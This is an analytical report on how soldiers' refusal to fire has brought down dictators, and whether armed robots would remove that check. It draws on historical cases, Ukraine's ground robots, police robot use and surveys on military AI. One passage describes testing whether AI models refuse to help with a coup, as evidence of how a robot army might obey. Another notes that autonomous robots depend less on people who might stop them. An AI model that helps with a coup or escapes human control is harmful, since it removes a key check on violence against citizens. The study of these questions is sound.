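Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army near Beijing, had refused in May to lead his men into the city. He thought the protests were a political problem that the army shouldn't settle. His superiors replaced him, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. His soldiers went in under other officers and were among those who opened fire.

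The leadership had also brought in units from other parts of the country, so it didn't depend on any one commander. According to Croissant and colleagues, there were isolated reports of soldiers mixing with demonstrators, but no intact unit changed sides, and the army killed hundreds of unarmed people. The army had no history of large-scale abuses, which makes it an exception to the pattern in their data. Xu's brave refusal ended his career but didn't stop the operation, because his superiors only needed to find another general who would obey.

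Four months later, many people in Leipzig feared that East Germany would do the same. On 8 October the country's leader, Erich Honecker, ordered regional party officials to prevent further demonstrations. The next evening about 70,000 people marched through the city, far more than the authorities had prepared for. Police, soldiers and factory militias were waiting, although some militiamen had refused to report for duty.

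Helmut Hackenberg, the senior party official in Leipzig that night, telephoned Egon Krenz, a member of the national leadership, to ask what to do. Krenz said he would call back. When no answer came, Hackenberg let the police withdraw, and Krenz approved the decision afterwards. Three other local party officials had already joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. The Soviet troops in East Germany stayed in their barracks. Within ten days, Honecker's colleagues had forced him out.

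Researchers at the German Institute for Global and Area Studies compared East Germany with Burma in 1988 and Sudan in 1985, and found that dictators fell when they could no longer credibly promise their generals rewards or threaten them with serious punishment. In Leipzig, nobody in the chain of command wanted to be responsible for a massacre for the sake of a leader who might soon lose power.

Delay did much to save the marchers. Hackenberg had been instructed to prevent the march, but he took the lack of a reply from Berlin as a reason to hold back. Armed machines with the same instruction would do whatever their designers had specified for a missing reply, which might be to wait or to carry out the last order they had received.

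### Egypt and Bahrain in 2011

The Egyptian army moved into Cairo on 28 January 2011, after protesters had driven the police from the streets. Accounts differ on whether President Hosni Mubarak ordered the troops to shoot. Three days later the army announced that it would not use force against the protesters. On 11 February Mubarak left office and the generals took power.

According to Barany, the generals had good salaries and ran a substantial part of the economy, but they were losing influence to the internal security services. They also despised President Mubarak's son Gamal, who was being prepared to succeed him, and blamed the government for youth unemployment and Islamic radicalism. So they had reasons to let Mubarak fall even though he had treated the army generously, and they couldn't take their conscripts' obedience for granted.

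Egyptians who had welcomed the soldiers in 2011 had less protection two years later. In July 2013 General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, and in August police and soldiers killed hundreds of Morsi's supporters in Cairo. The army still relied on conscripts, but this time its leaders wanted the protests to end, and Egyptians were deeply divided about Morsi.

In Bahrain, most of the protesters were Shia Muslims, while the royal family and the army were Sunni. The monarchy had made it hard for Shia citizens to become soldiers and had recruited Sunnis from abroad. Like the slave soldiers imported by medieval sultans, these recruits had few ties to the people they might have to fight. Soldiers fired on marchers in the capital in February 2011. In March, after Saudi and Emirati forces entered the country, the security forces cleared the main protest camp.

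Barany thinks the army would have stayed loyal to the king even without the foreign intervention, which only made its job easier. He also says Bahrain's was the only Arab revolt of that period in which protesters did not fraternise with soldiers. Bahrain is good evidence that a government can keep its soldiers from refusing orders by recruiting foreigners. But Bahrain's protesters also lacked the broad support across religious groups that Egypt's had, so foreign recruitment may explain only part of the difference.

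### Bangladesh in 2024

Students in Bangladesh began protesting in July 2024 against a quota system for government jobs, and their protests grew into a revolt against the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina. In a recorded phone call that month, she said she had authorised the security forces to use lethal weapons. Police and paramilitary units obeyed for weeks, and United Nations investigators later estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died between 1 July and 15 August, most of them shot by the security forces.

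The army had been helping to enforce a curfew since 20 July. On 3 August its chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, met officers who were unhappy about the shootings. Officers later said that he held an online meeting with his generals the following night, and that they decided their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a new curfew. Large crowds entered Dhaka the next day, and Hasina fled to India.

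She had appointed Waker only weeks earlier, and he was related to her by marriage. The size of the protests, the anger of his junior officers and public criticism from retired commanders outweighed these ties. The UN's human rights chief later said that his office had warned the army that it could lose its role in peacekeeping missions, which earn money for the country and its soldiers, if it took part in repression. The army said it had received no such message.

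The generals' refusal probably prevented a much larger massacre on 5 August. But it came only after hundreds of people had died and Hasina already looked weak, as we would expect if soldiers' decisions depend partly on how strong a movement looks. The chance that soldiers would refuse orders gave people who marched in July much less protection than those who marched in August.

### How rulers secure their forces

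Because troops may not obey, many rulers create a second armed force to balance the army, such as Iran's Revolutionary Guards. This often makes a coup harder to organise, but it hasn't reliably made the army fire on crowds. Croissant and colleagues studied 40 dictators. The army used violence to defend 12 of the 28 who had at least one agency to watch or counter it, and seven of the 12 who had none.

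A favoured force tends to annoy the army it is supposed to balance. In Ghana, President Kwame Nkrumah's guard regiment deepened the officers' resentment of him, and the army overthrew him in 1966. The favoured force may also turn on the ruler. In Ethiopia, Emperor Haile Selassie's own Imperial Guard attempted a coup in 1960 while he was abroad.

Recruiting by ethnicity, religion or home region worked better. Armies whose leaders had been chosen this way used violence in 11 of 17 crises, compared with 8 of the other 23. In 1980 the South Korean ruler Chun Doo-hwan sent soldiers from his home province to suppress protests in the rival city of Kwangju, where hundreds of people died in the clashes. But the method failed there in 1987, when protests spread to every region of South Korea and the middle class joined them.

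A government can also post soldiers away from people they know. According to Barany, the Soviet Union usually mixed conscripts of different nationalities and sent them to distant republics. It didn't trust some mostly Muslim groups with weapons, so it put them in construction battalions. Soldiers from elsewhere are less likely to recognise anybody in the crowd, but moving them takes time and they may not know the city.

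Chin and colleagues studied personal control more broadly, using data on dictatorships from 1946 to 2010. They measured whether a dictator had created a loyal paramilitary force, commanded the security forces directly, controlled senior appointments, and purged or promoted officers based on personal loyalty. Under dictators with more of this control, major nonviolent uprisings were less likely to begin, and those that did met more repression and were less likely to lead to democracy. A former mercenary in Libya recalled that dispersing a crowd was "very easy," since his unit would kill three or four people at the front and the rest would run.

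When a ruler favours loyalists, the officers who lose out have less reason to defend him. Neu (2021) studied civil resistance campaigns from 1950 to 2011 and found that a dictator's personal control made an army more likely to defect than to stage a coup. Officers divided between loyalists and outsiders struggle to act together. Chin and colleagues warn that such an army may split during an uprising, with some units fighting for the ruler and others against him, as happened in Libya, Syria and Yemen. Loyalists may also be poor soldiers, which matters far more against a foreign army than against unarmed demonstrators.

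### Political supervision and coups

The most thorough way to control human soldiers is to put supervisors inside every unit. *The Durability of Client Regimes* (Casey, 2020) compared dictatorships sponsored by great powers between 1946 and 2010. Sponsorship by the United States, France or Britain was not associated with longer survival, but Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk of regime collapse. Casey attributes this to the way the Soviet Union helped its clients prevent coups.

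He describes the system in an interview, Democracy Paradox's *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats*. After the revolution, the Bolsheviks needed the old tsarist officers to fight for them but didn't trust them, so they placed a party official, or commissar, beside each commander to countersign his orders. A member of the secret police watched for disloyalty, and the party recruited members throughout the ranks. A plotter had to hide from all of them. The system was strong enough for Stalin to execute about 60 per cent of his most senior officers in the purges without provoking a coup attempt.

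In Casey's data, no army overthrew a Soviet-backed regime, while American-backed regimes suffered many coups. The United States built armies on its own model, with professional officers who had considerable independence. In South Vietnam, this made the army a dangerous rival to President Ngo Dinh Diem. American-trained paratroopers nearly removed him in 1960, and only a separate paramilitary force held them off until help arrived. He responded with more purges, and in 1963 the army overthrew him.

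Supervision works well, but some dictators don't adopt it because officers hate it and may launch a coup to stop it. Casey sees three ways for a dictator to get past this danger. He can build a new army after winning a revolution, have the Soviet Union impose the system, or survive the coup attempt by luck, as Muammar Gaddafi did in 1975. By the end of Gaddafi's rule, his army couldn't get ammunition without permission from military intelligence, which helped prevent a coup but made it harder to prepare for a war.

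Preventing coups is also easier than making soldiers fire on crowds. The armies of East Germany and Czechoslovakia developed under Soviet supervision. Neither overthrew its government, but both stayed in their barracks while those governments fell in 1989. The secret police may watch an officer too closely for him to plot, but he can still hold back when nobody insists that he act. The supervisors were people too, and by 1989 they had as many doubts about the future as the officers did.

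### What machines would and would not replace

A dictator who relies on people has to choose, to some extent, between safety at home and strength abroad. An excellent army may remove him, but if he guards against that by promoting relatives and withholding ammunition, his army may lose to a neighbour. Reliable armed machines could end this dilemma by being both obedient and good at fighting. They wouldn't resent a favoured unit, and a ruler wouldn't need to bring in foreign soldiers or move soldiers around the country to keep them apart from the public.

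With machines, a general would also no longer have to fear that his troops would disobey. Waker had to consider what his junior officers would do if he told them to fire. A general with an automated force could still refuse for moral reasons, or because he feared a trial or hoped to be on the winning side, but he couldn't use the excuse that his soldiers wouldn't do it. If a ruler wanted to replace him, as China's leaders replaced Xu, that would also be easier, because his successor wouldn't have to win over the ranks.

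The 40 crises allow a crude estimate of how much difference it made when armies refused. In the 21 crises in which the army stood aside, backed the protesters or staged a coup, 19 rulers lost office within a year, and at least 13 of the countries were democracies five years later. If all 21 armies had obeyed, and the results had matched those in the 19 crises where armies did obey, about 13 rulers would still have lost office, but only five or six of the countries would have been democracies five years later.

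This calculation probably overstates how much the armies' choices helped democracy, because some countries where soldiers stood aside were more ready for it anyway. It may also understate how much safer machines would make a ruler. Some of the 12 rulers who fell after their armies used violence fell because the armed forces split. In Venezuela in 1958, mutinies drove Marcos Pérez Jiménez into exile, and an automated force might not have mutinied. But Gomułka's colleagues could have voted him out whether men or machines had cleared the shipyards, provided he didn't have sole control of the machines.

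## Robots now in combat, procurement and policing

Ukrainian troops sent ground robots on 31,769 supply and evacuation missions in November 2026, about one every 80 seconds, up from 7,511 in January. The total from January to November was 203,019, according to defence ministry figures in *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*, an article from the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. Units log each mission in Delta, the army's battlefield-management system, and specialists at Brave1, a defence technology body, check the records. Units have a reason to exaggerate because missions earn them points that they can exchange for equipment.

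Most of these robots are low vehicles on wheels or tracks, and a person steers them by radio, satellite link or fibre-optic cable. They carry loads of 200 to 300 kilograms, according to *Machines instead of people* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026). An automated force would need robots that bring water to trenches as well as robot soldiers.

### Mostly deliveries

Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade has a battalion of ground robots. About 95 per cent of the robots' tasks involve supplies or evacuation and only 2 per cent involve combat, according to *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026). An officer in the battalion gave a similar figure in an interview with Koval (2026), in *UGVs Are Basically Glovo at War*. (Glovo is a food delivery service, and UGV stands for uncrewed ground vehicle.) If the whole army used its robots in the same proportions, it would have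 carried out roughly 670 robot combat missions in November, or 22 a day along the entire front. This estimate is crude because it relies on one brigade.

An article in Deccan Herald gave a much higher figure of more than 9,000 missions in March 2026 by robots with explosives, guns or rockets, but it probably mistook deliveries for attacks. The ministry counted 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January and 14,059 in May, and a March figure of just over 9,000 would fit between them.

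Robots took over deliveries first because the last few kilometres to the front had become dangerous. Russian drones can now see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the front. Trucks can bring ammunition and food to a depot in the rear. From there, soldiers used to carry the loads by pickup, then by motorcycle or all-terrain vehicle, and finally on their backs.

The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons of supplies in January 2025, and a year later they were delivering 300 tons a month. At 200 to 300 kilograms a load, 300 tons takes 1,000 to 1,500 trips that nobody had to make in person. The brigade also reports that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations of the wounded and the dead.

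A Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. His comrades sent six robots to fetch him, and all six were destroyed. The seventh travelled 64 kilometres and brought him back alive. The robots made this rescue possible, since a commander would probably not have sacrificed six teams of soldiers to save one man.

### The assault near Lyptsi

In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked a Russian position near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, using only ground and aerial drones. Officers who took part described the attack in Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025) and in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's First Robot-Only Assault*. Both accounts come from the Ukrainian side, which had a strong incentive to present the attack as a success.

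The brigade's commander asked several units whether they could organise such an assault within a week. An officer who advised them expected it to fail. Five to seven people started the planning, and more joined for the rehearsals. Ground robots can get stuck in a crater that a soldier would walk around, so the planners mapped exact routes from detailed aerial images. They updated the maps almost daily, because one rainstorm could make a route impassable.

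At a training ground, the team measured how quickly the robots could cross different kinds of terrain. They rehearsed the assault three times. They worried most that the Russians would spot the robots early and blow up the explosives the robots carried, which might destroy the whole force. Two days before the attack, the team moved the robots to their starting points.

About 30 drones took part in the assault, while dozens more flew surveillance overhead. Some ground robots carried machine guns, and others carried explosives to detonate at the target. The assault also used large bomber drones and small FPV drones, which a pilot flies using video from the drone's camera. One FPV drone had an assault rifle attached. Every machine had its own pilot, and no software coordinated them as a swarm. The pilots worked from different locations and followed a shared video feed.

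The attack took an hour or two. A robot with a machine gun fired on the position, and another carrying explosives reached its target in dense forest. The blast destroyed fortifications and cleared enough trees for the aerial drones to see the rest of the position. The Russian troops shot at the machines with mortars and small arms and sent FPV drones after them, but by the Ukrainian account they destroyed none. Mud caused more trouble than the Russians did, with one robot getting stuck and another bogging down on the way back.

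Infantry then moved in and secured the position, which Ukraine still held two months later. Fewer than 100 soldiers took part in the robot operation, including pilots, planners and support staff, or up to three for each attacking drone. The robots kept soldiers out of the most dangerous part of the assault, but they didn't reduce the number needed to carry it out, and they couldn't occupy the position they had captured.

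### Taking a position and holding it

President Volodymyr Zelensky announced in April 2026 that machines alone had captured an enemy position for the first time in the war. 404 Media noted that he didn't say which operation he meant. Lyptsi doesn't fit his description well, because infantry followed the robots there. Deccan Herald connects the announcement with a summer 2025 attack in the Kharkiv region on a trench that Ukrainian soldiers had died trying to storm.

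In that attack, several robots each carried about 30 kilograms of explosives towards the trench. An aerial drone dropped a bomb to help clear the way, and one robot drove in and exploded while the others waited. Someone in the trench then held up a cardboard sign offering to surrender. Two Russian soldiers climbed out and walked to the Ukrainian lines.

Because they surrendered, the Ukrainians didn't have to search the trench, a job that ground robots do badly. According to the Lowy Institute, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said that uncrewed systems had helped make more than 100 Russian soldiers surrender over the winter.

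In February 2026, Ukrainian forces in Kupiansk used robots to destroy a school occupied by Russian soldiers rather than search it. The school had thick walls, and the Russians had put nets over the windows to keep drones out. The robots set off at night in a snowstorm, while their operators worked from a city far behind the front. One robot fired rockets that forced the Russians away from the windows. Two more drove up to or into the school and exploded, setting off the ammunition stored there. According to the Ukrainian commander, the building collapsed on at least nine soldiers. This was an effective way to take a military position, but it would be of little use to police trying to arrest one man in a block of flats.

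Robots have also defended ground. In the summer of 2025 a single robot with a heavy machine gun held an intersection for 45 days, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). Aerial drones watched the area continuously and sent targeting data to the robot's remote operator. But most ground robots last only about a day before their batteries run out or the enemy destroys them, so someone presumably serviced this one many times during the 45 days. Soldiers may have to go forward to change a robot's batteries.

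In July 2026, an uncrewed boat landed a robot armed with a machine gun on Kinburn Spit, on the Black Sea coast, to attack Russian targets. Ukrainian commandos had landed there themselves two years earlier.

In November, Russian Telegram channels reported that 28 armed Ukrainian robots had attacked near Lyman. Two had automatic grenade launchers, 18 had anti-tank weapons and eight carried explosives to detonate at the target, according to Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. The Russians said they had repelled the attack. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines*, credits Russian drones, but expects a later attempt might get through because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. If the reports are right, machines did much of the fighting on both sides, and people steered at least most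 of them.

### Losses, prices and crews

Mines, drones and bad terrain routinely destroy ground robots. In late 2025 the head of Tencore, a Ukrainian manufacturer, said that one brigade was losing two to five a day. The armed robot that defended the intersection costs between $10,000 and $30,000. If the brigade's robots cost about as much, its losses were between $600,000 and $4.5 million a month. Armour would save some robots but make them heavier, hotter and more expensive, so Ukraine has mostly accepted higher losses and replaced the robots quickly.

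An army can accept such losses when each robot may save a soldier's life. In peacetime, a robot would mainly save a soldier's pay, so it would have to last for years to be worth its price.

The ministry had ordered more than 22,000 ground robots by the middle of 2026, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025. That implies about 11,000 or 12,000 for 2025, but the officer Koval interviewed said the state had bought 15,000. One figure may count orders and the other deliveries. The robots have become ordinary equipment, and the number of Ukrainian units using them rose from 117 in January 2026 to 230 in May.

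Russia has at least 32 models of ground robot and has used at least 20 of them in combat, but its robots have carried out far fewer missions than Ukraine's. Its losses are uncertain. Ukraine announced that it had hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but Vivdych (2026) pointed out in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that its General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022. The totals may be based on different definitions of a hit, but they can't both be complete counts of the same thing.

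Bidochko reports that each additional drone in Ukraine still generally requires another operator. The operators also need mechanics, welders, radio technicians and network engineers. The officer in Koval's interview runs a school that trained about 1,200 people in a year, including 257 serving soldiers who completed its advanced course, but his unit still had too few people for its growing number of tasks. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) concludes that remote operation doesn't drastically reduce the number of personnel an army needs. Its advantage is that the operator survives when the robot is destroyed. Trench Art's *An All-Robot Ukrainian Assault Team Terrorized Russian Troops Into Surrendering* also says the Ukrainians value robots for reducing casualties, though robots don't reduce the number of jobs.

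Self-driving robots could let one operator look after several machines. A supply trip of 20 kilometres takes more than an hour even at a robot's usual top speed of about 15 kilometres an hour, and somebody has to watch the screen throughout. If a trip takes two hours and the robot needs help for only ten minutes of it, one operator could look after at most twelve robots. In late November 2026 a Ukrainian ground robot completed an autonomous mission of nearly 20 kilometres, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First*. But this was a single trip, and the head of Ark Robotics, a company that makes such systems, estimates that no more than 1 per cent of the technology in combat is truly autonomous.

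Operators also depend on the communication link. Many use Starlink, the satellite network of the American company SpaceX, and since mid-2026 Russia has used new jamming equipment against it. A robot that loses its video link may be stranded in a crater, so Ukrainian engineers are working on robots that can continue a mission or return by themselves when the link fails. Such robots would also depend less on anyone who might want to stop them.

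### Which jobs machines have taken

| Task in Ukraine | What robots do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying supplies to the front | Up to 90 per cent of deliveries in one regiment | Load, steer and repair the robots |
| Evacuating casualties | All battlefield evacuations in one brigade | Steer the robots and treat the wounded |
| Laying and clearing mines | Regular work in some units | Plan the routes and steer |
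| Guarding a position | One robot held an intersection for 45 days | Watch for the enemy, operate the gun and service the robot |
| Attacking a position | About 2 per cent of one brigade's robot tasks are combat of any kind | Plan the attack, steer the machines and usually follow with infantry |
| Holding captured ground | Rarely | Nearly all of it |

Of the work soldiers do, machines have come closest to taking over the physical job of crossing dangerous ground, though people still drive them from a shelter or a distant city. Ukraine's emerging concept for using the robots isn't meant to replace soldiers, according to the Modern War Institute. The officer in Koval's interview hopes that robots will take over high-risk jobs so that people can move to safer ones, and that AI might eventually reduce the need for people.

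Soldiers who operate robots from a distance can still refuse to steer or fire, but distance may make refusal a weaker check. A conscript on a street can see that a crowd is unarmed and may hear someone call his name, while an operator in another city relies on a camera and what his commander tells him. The war in Ukraine doesn't show whether such an operator would be more willing to fire on civilians, because Ukraine's operators are defending their own country from an invasion.

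The war is also a poor test of what an army would do after civilian labour is automated. Ukraine adopted ground robots because soldiers were dying and recruits were scarce. Its civilian economy still runs on human labour, as do the workshops of the more than 200 companies that make the robots. Each robot needs its own operator because of the limits of 2026 software, and we can't tell from the war whether an army would keep its operators and mechanics once machines could do their jobs.

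Ukraine's experience shows that an army under pressure will accept clumsy machines. It used large numbers of vehicles that could manage one job on a known route, rather than waiting for robots that could do everything a soldier does. This supports the idea that armies would automate task by task, with the infantry who search and hold ground among the last to be replaced.

Other armies might find the change harder. Ukraine's robots travel short distances from their own workshops. Bidochko points out that an army fighting overseas would have to bring spare parts, repair teams and communications with it. The Ukrainian General Staff estimated in 2024 that systematic use of ground robots could cut losses in the units they support by up to 30 per cent, but it based that estimate on a war with fairly stable front lines, where units reuse the same supply routes.

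### Humanoids

A humanoid robot could, in principle, climb stairs, open doors and use weapons designed for human hands, abilities that wheeled robots lack when searching a building. Several governments are paying for research on military humanoids, but US funding is small and none of the evidence shows armed humanoids serving in regular units.

The US Army ran a competition called xTechHumanoid in 2026 to find commercial humanoids that soldiers might use. The rules offered up to two prizes of $75,000 for complete robots and up to three of $30,000 for components such as hands or sensors, according to the U.S. Army's *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*. Winners could also compete for follow-on contracts from a fund of up to $1.25 million. *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Army announced five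 winners on 29 September, including the developer of a humanoid named Alex. The Army is paying to learn what humanoids can do and hasn't committed to buying a fleet. The prizes total at most $240,000, enough to buy between eight and 24 armed ground robots at Ukrainian prices.

Parakilas (2026) writes in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?* that Foundation, a San Francisco company, has $24 million in research contracts to test its humanoids with the US military, and that two of its Phantom Mk1 robots have reportedly been tested in Ukraine. In September 2026 Fedorov, who had by then left the defence ministry, challenged developers to achieve the first confirmed battlefield result with a humanoid within six months, which implies that he thought nobody had yet done so.

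China has the strongest industrial base for making humanoids. Chinese companies shipped about 95 per cent of the world's humanoids in 2025, according to TechSpot. In September 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 100 Chinese military procurement notices, patents, studies and other documents. It found that China's defence establishment was speeding up research on humanoids and planning to eventually use them in war. The Star's *From dance floor to war* (2026) describes how researchers had modelled humanoids in an urban assault force and as infiltrators behind enemy lines.

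The review came soon after Beijing hosted the World Humanoid Robot Games, where robots boxed, danced and sprinted. Two days after the Games, the Chinese army's newspaper called for researchers to move the technology faster from laboratories to military training grounds. Yet Reuters found no evidence of an armed humanoid with an operational Chinese army unit, according to Humanoid.guide's *China accelerates research into military humanoid robots*. The machines still used a lot of energy and were unreliable outside controlled demonstrations. The army could be keeping such a weapon secret, but the research papers describe problems that a fielded weapon would already have overcome.

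Wheels and tracks are simpler and cheaper than legs, and easier to repair with available parts. A wheeled robot can stop and switch off its motors without falling over, while a humanoid usually has to use power to keep its balance. That matters for a machine that may have to wait for hours beside a road. A low vehicle is also harder to see and hit than something the height of a man, and it can carry a heavy battery without becoming unstable.

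Legs are most useful on stairs, rubble and broken ground, where human infantry can still climb and wade better than robots can. A humanoid that could do this reliably under fire could take over the searching and holding of ground that wheeled robots leave to soldiers. Automating civilian work would also benefit humanoids more than military vehicles, since factories and homes might buy humanoids by the million. The present advantage of wheels is therefore weak evidence of how prices and performance would compare after that automation.

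### South Korea's shortage of recruits

South Korea's army has lost soldiers faster than machines have replaced them. According to a defence ministry report that a member of parliament released in August 2025, the armed forces had about 450,000 troops that July, roughly 20 per cent fewer than six years earlier and about 50,000 fewer than needed to keep the country ready for war. North Korea has more than a million troops.

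South Korea's plans to expand its drone forces and station fewer troops on its border go far beyond what it has shown in use. It tested armed sentry robots on the border as early as 2010. The robots could detect an intruder and fire if a human operator authorised the shot. Sixteen years later, thousands of troops still guarded the border.

The robot training centre and the army's October 2026 demonstration are evidence of intent and some funding, but not evidence that a machine can stand guard through a Korean winter or tell a defector from a spy.

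South Korea shows that a shortage of recruits can force an army to shrink before robots are ready. The government may then leave posts empty, hire more professional soldiers or ask more of its conscripts. If its plans for robots succeed, however, conscripts will become less important, even though no one set out to weaken them.

### The American budget

In June 2025 the Pentagon gave autonomy its own section in a budget request for the first time. It asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems in the 2026 fiscal year. About $9.4 billion was for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater vessels and about $210 million for ground vehicles. Another $1.2 billion was for software and for making different systems work together.

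The total was less than 2 per cent of a defence request of about $1 trillion, which also has to pay for more than a million active troops. The request doesn't show what Congress approved or what the armed forces received. It also came more than a year before the plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, so it is better as a baseline than as a measure of current spending.

The Pentagon asked for about 45 times as much for aircraft as for ground vehicles. Aircraft and ships meet fewer obstacles than ground vehicles, and the United States was preparing mainly for a war across an ocean. But ground forces are the ones that occupy cities, guard parliaments and face crowds. An army could therefore automate much of its fighting power against foreign enemies and still rely on people for the tasks that matter most in a coup or an uprising.

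Two large American ground robot programmes, Future Combat Systems and the Robotic Combat Vehicle, stalled over cost or the vehicles' ability to survive. The Army has since started another, Mission Autonomy, which aims to combine existing systems for engineering, artillery and supply. Bidochko warns that a procurement system designed to buy 40 machines over ten years can't buy 4,000 that will be obsolete within months.

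### Armed machines at home

In July 2016 police in Dallas used a bomb-disposal robot to kill a man who had shot five officers dead. He had taken cover in a college building, and several hours of negotiation had failed. Officers attached about a pound of explosive to the robot's arm, steered it close to him and detonated the charge. It was the first known case of American police killing someone with a robot.

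Police in Dallas had bought the robot for bomb disposal and took only a few hours to turn it into a weapon, which they operated remotely, with people making every decision. They used it because they thought the gunman would probably shoot any officer who approached him. Soldiers in Kupiansk reasoned the same way when they sent explosives into a building they didn't want to enter. A ban on buying armed robots would not have prevented the robot's use in Dallas, because it was unarmed when the police bought it.

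After California began requiring local bodies to approve their police forces' use of military equipment, San Francisco's elected supervisors voted 8 to 3 on 29 November 2022 to let police use robots for lethal force when lives were in imminent danger and no other option would be adequate. The police said they had no plans to put guns on robots but might use explosives against a violent suspect. A week later, after protests, the supervisors banned lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

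San Francisco's reversal, which took only a week, shows that residents can stop armed police robots when the law requires officials they can vote out to decide the question in a public vote. But the city had functioning courts, a free press and a police force with no urgent need for the robots, so the case is weak evidence of what a government that fears an uprising would do.

In March 2025 a task force set up by the office of Haiti's prime minister began using drones carrying explosives against the gangs that controlled most of the capital, Port-au-Prince. A private security company founded by the American Erik Prince helped with the operations. The strikes had killed hundreds of people by the end of 2025, according to the United Nations and human rights organisations. One strike, in the Cité Soleil district in September, killed at least eight children.

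The government was using the drones against gangs that had murdered and raped thousands of people and driven the police out of whole neighbourhoods. Many residents wanted somebody to fight the gangs. The drones let a weak state attack places where its police couldn't go. A drone can kill a gang leader, but the state still needed people to hold the ground, as in Ukraine, and to patrol streets, question witnesses and reopen schools.

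Haiti also shows that a government can reduce its dependence on its own police by combining cheap drones with foreign contractors, much as Bahrain recruited soldiers abroad. It doesn't need autonomous weapons, or even many machines. Residents who objected to a strike had no soldiers nearby whom they could try to persuade.

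## Surveys and experiments on public consent and AI refusal

Voters' reluctance to see their soldiers killed is part of what holds a democratic government back from war. Machines could weaken this restraint long before anyone built an automated force, because a government would only have to replace the soldiers most likely to die. Researchers can study this effect by having people read about an invented war and asking whether they support it. They can also ask an AI model to help with a coup and see whether it refuses, which gives indirect evidence of whether a robot army would obey an order to attack a parliament.

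### Support for military AI in nine countries

For Jungherr and colleagues, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The three non-lethal uses were finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending safe evacuation routes, and controlling drones that jam enemy communications. The three lethal uses were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attacks during a battle, and destroying enemy units without human intervention.

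In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones. They minded losing human control mainly when the machine could kill. Among the non-lethal uses, average support across the nine countries was only 0.06 points lower for the self-directed jamming drones than for the evacuation advice, which a human could ignore. Among the lethal uses, it was 0.42 points lower for the autonomous weapon than for the system that suggested attacks.

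| Country | Analyses satellite images | Suggests attacks during battle | Destroys enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.28 | 5.06 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
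| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.45 | 3.89 |

The autonomous weapon scored below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in Britain. A dangerous neighbour doesn't explain the ranking by itself, since Taiwan and Finland both have one and are far apart in the table. The comparison between countries is also rough, because people may use the scale differently in different languages. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in overall support, and the rest was between people in the same country.

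The same respondents strongly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Average agreement ranged from 5.49 out of 7 in China to 6.17 in Germany. Italy averaged 6.14, yet Italians rated a weapon that makes such decisions fairly favorably, at 4.65. The wording may explain some of the gap, because the survey described a "defence system" that attacks enemy units on a battlefield, which is about the most acceptable use of an autonomous weapon. It didn't ask about using one against a crowd at home, which might horrify people who approve of the battlefield use.

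Support for military AI depended most on what people thought of AI in general. With other attitudes held constant, each additional point in people's rating of AI's benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support for its military uses, compared with 0.17 for each additional point of hawkishness. Voters might therefore become more willing to accept armed machines if civilian automation made most people better off, although a survey taken at one time can't show that one attitude causes the other. Fear of AI is not a dependable source of opposition to robot soldiers. People who worried more about AI's risks were slightly more supportive of its military uses, perhaps because they expected rival countries to build the weapons anyway.

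In France, 28.5 per cent of respondents said they couldn't assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. People who opposed lethal autonomy on principle were more likely to give no rating, so the averages in the table probably overstate approval slightly.

### Whether voters mind war less when soldiers are safe

*The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2015) tested whether danger to soldiers affects support for a war, which the survey didn't do. More than 3,000 Americans took part, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks. Each person read one of 12 invented news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen, with about 300 readers per story. The attack used drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and its aim was to fight terrorists, stop mass killings, punish a state that threatened oil shipments, or save a government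 from violent overthrow. The stories were assigned at random, so any consistent difference in support should come from the stories and not from the readers.

Respondents expected the fewest American casualties from drones and the most from ground troops, as the experiment's design required. They supported drone attacks more than ground attacks for all four aims, and more than attacks by piloted aircraft for every aim except stopping mass killings.

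But the differences were small. On a four-step scale, average support was just below "somewhat approve" for drones and further towards "somewhat disapprove" for the other kinds of attack. Switching from ground troops to drones changed support by about as much as support differed between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could tip a closely divided public towards war but probably couldn't make an unpopular war popular.

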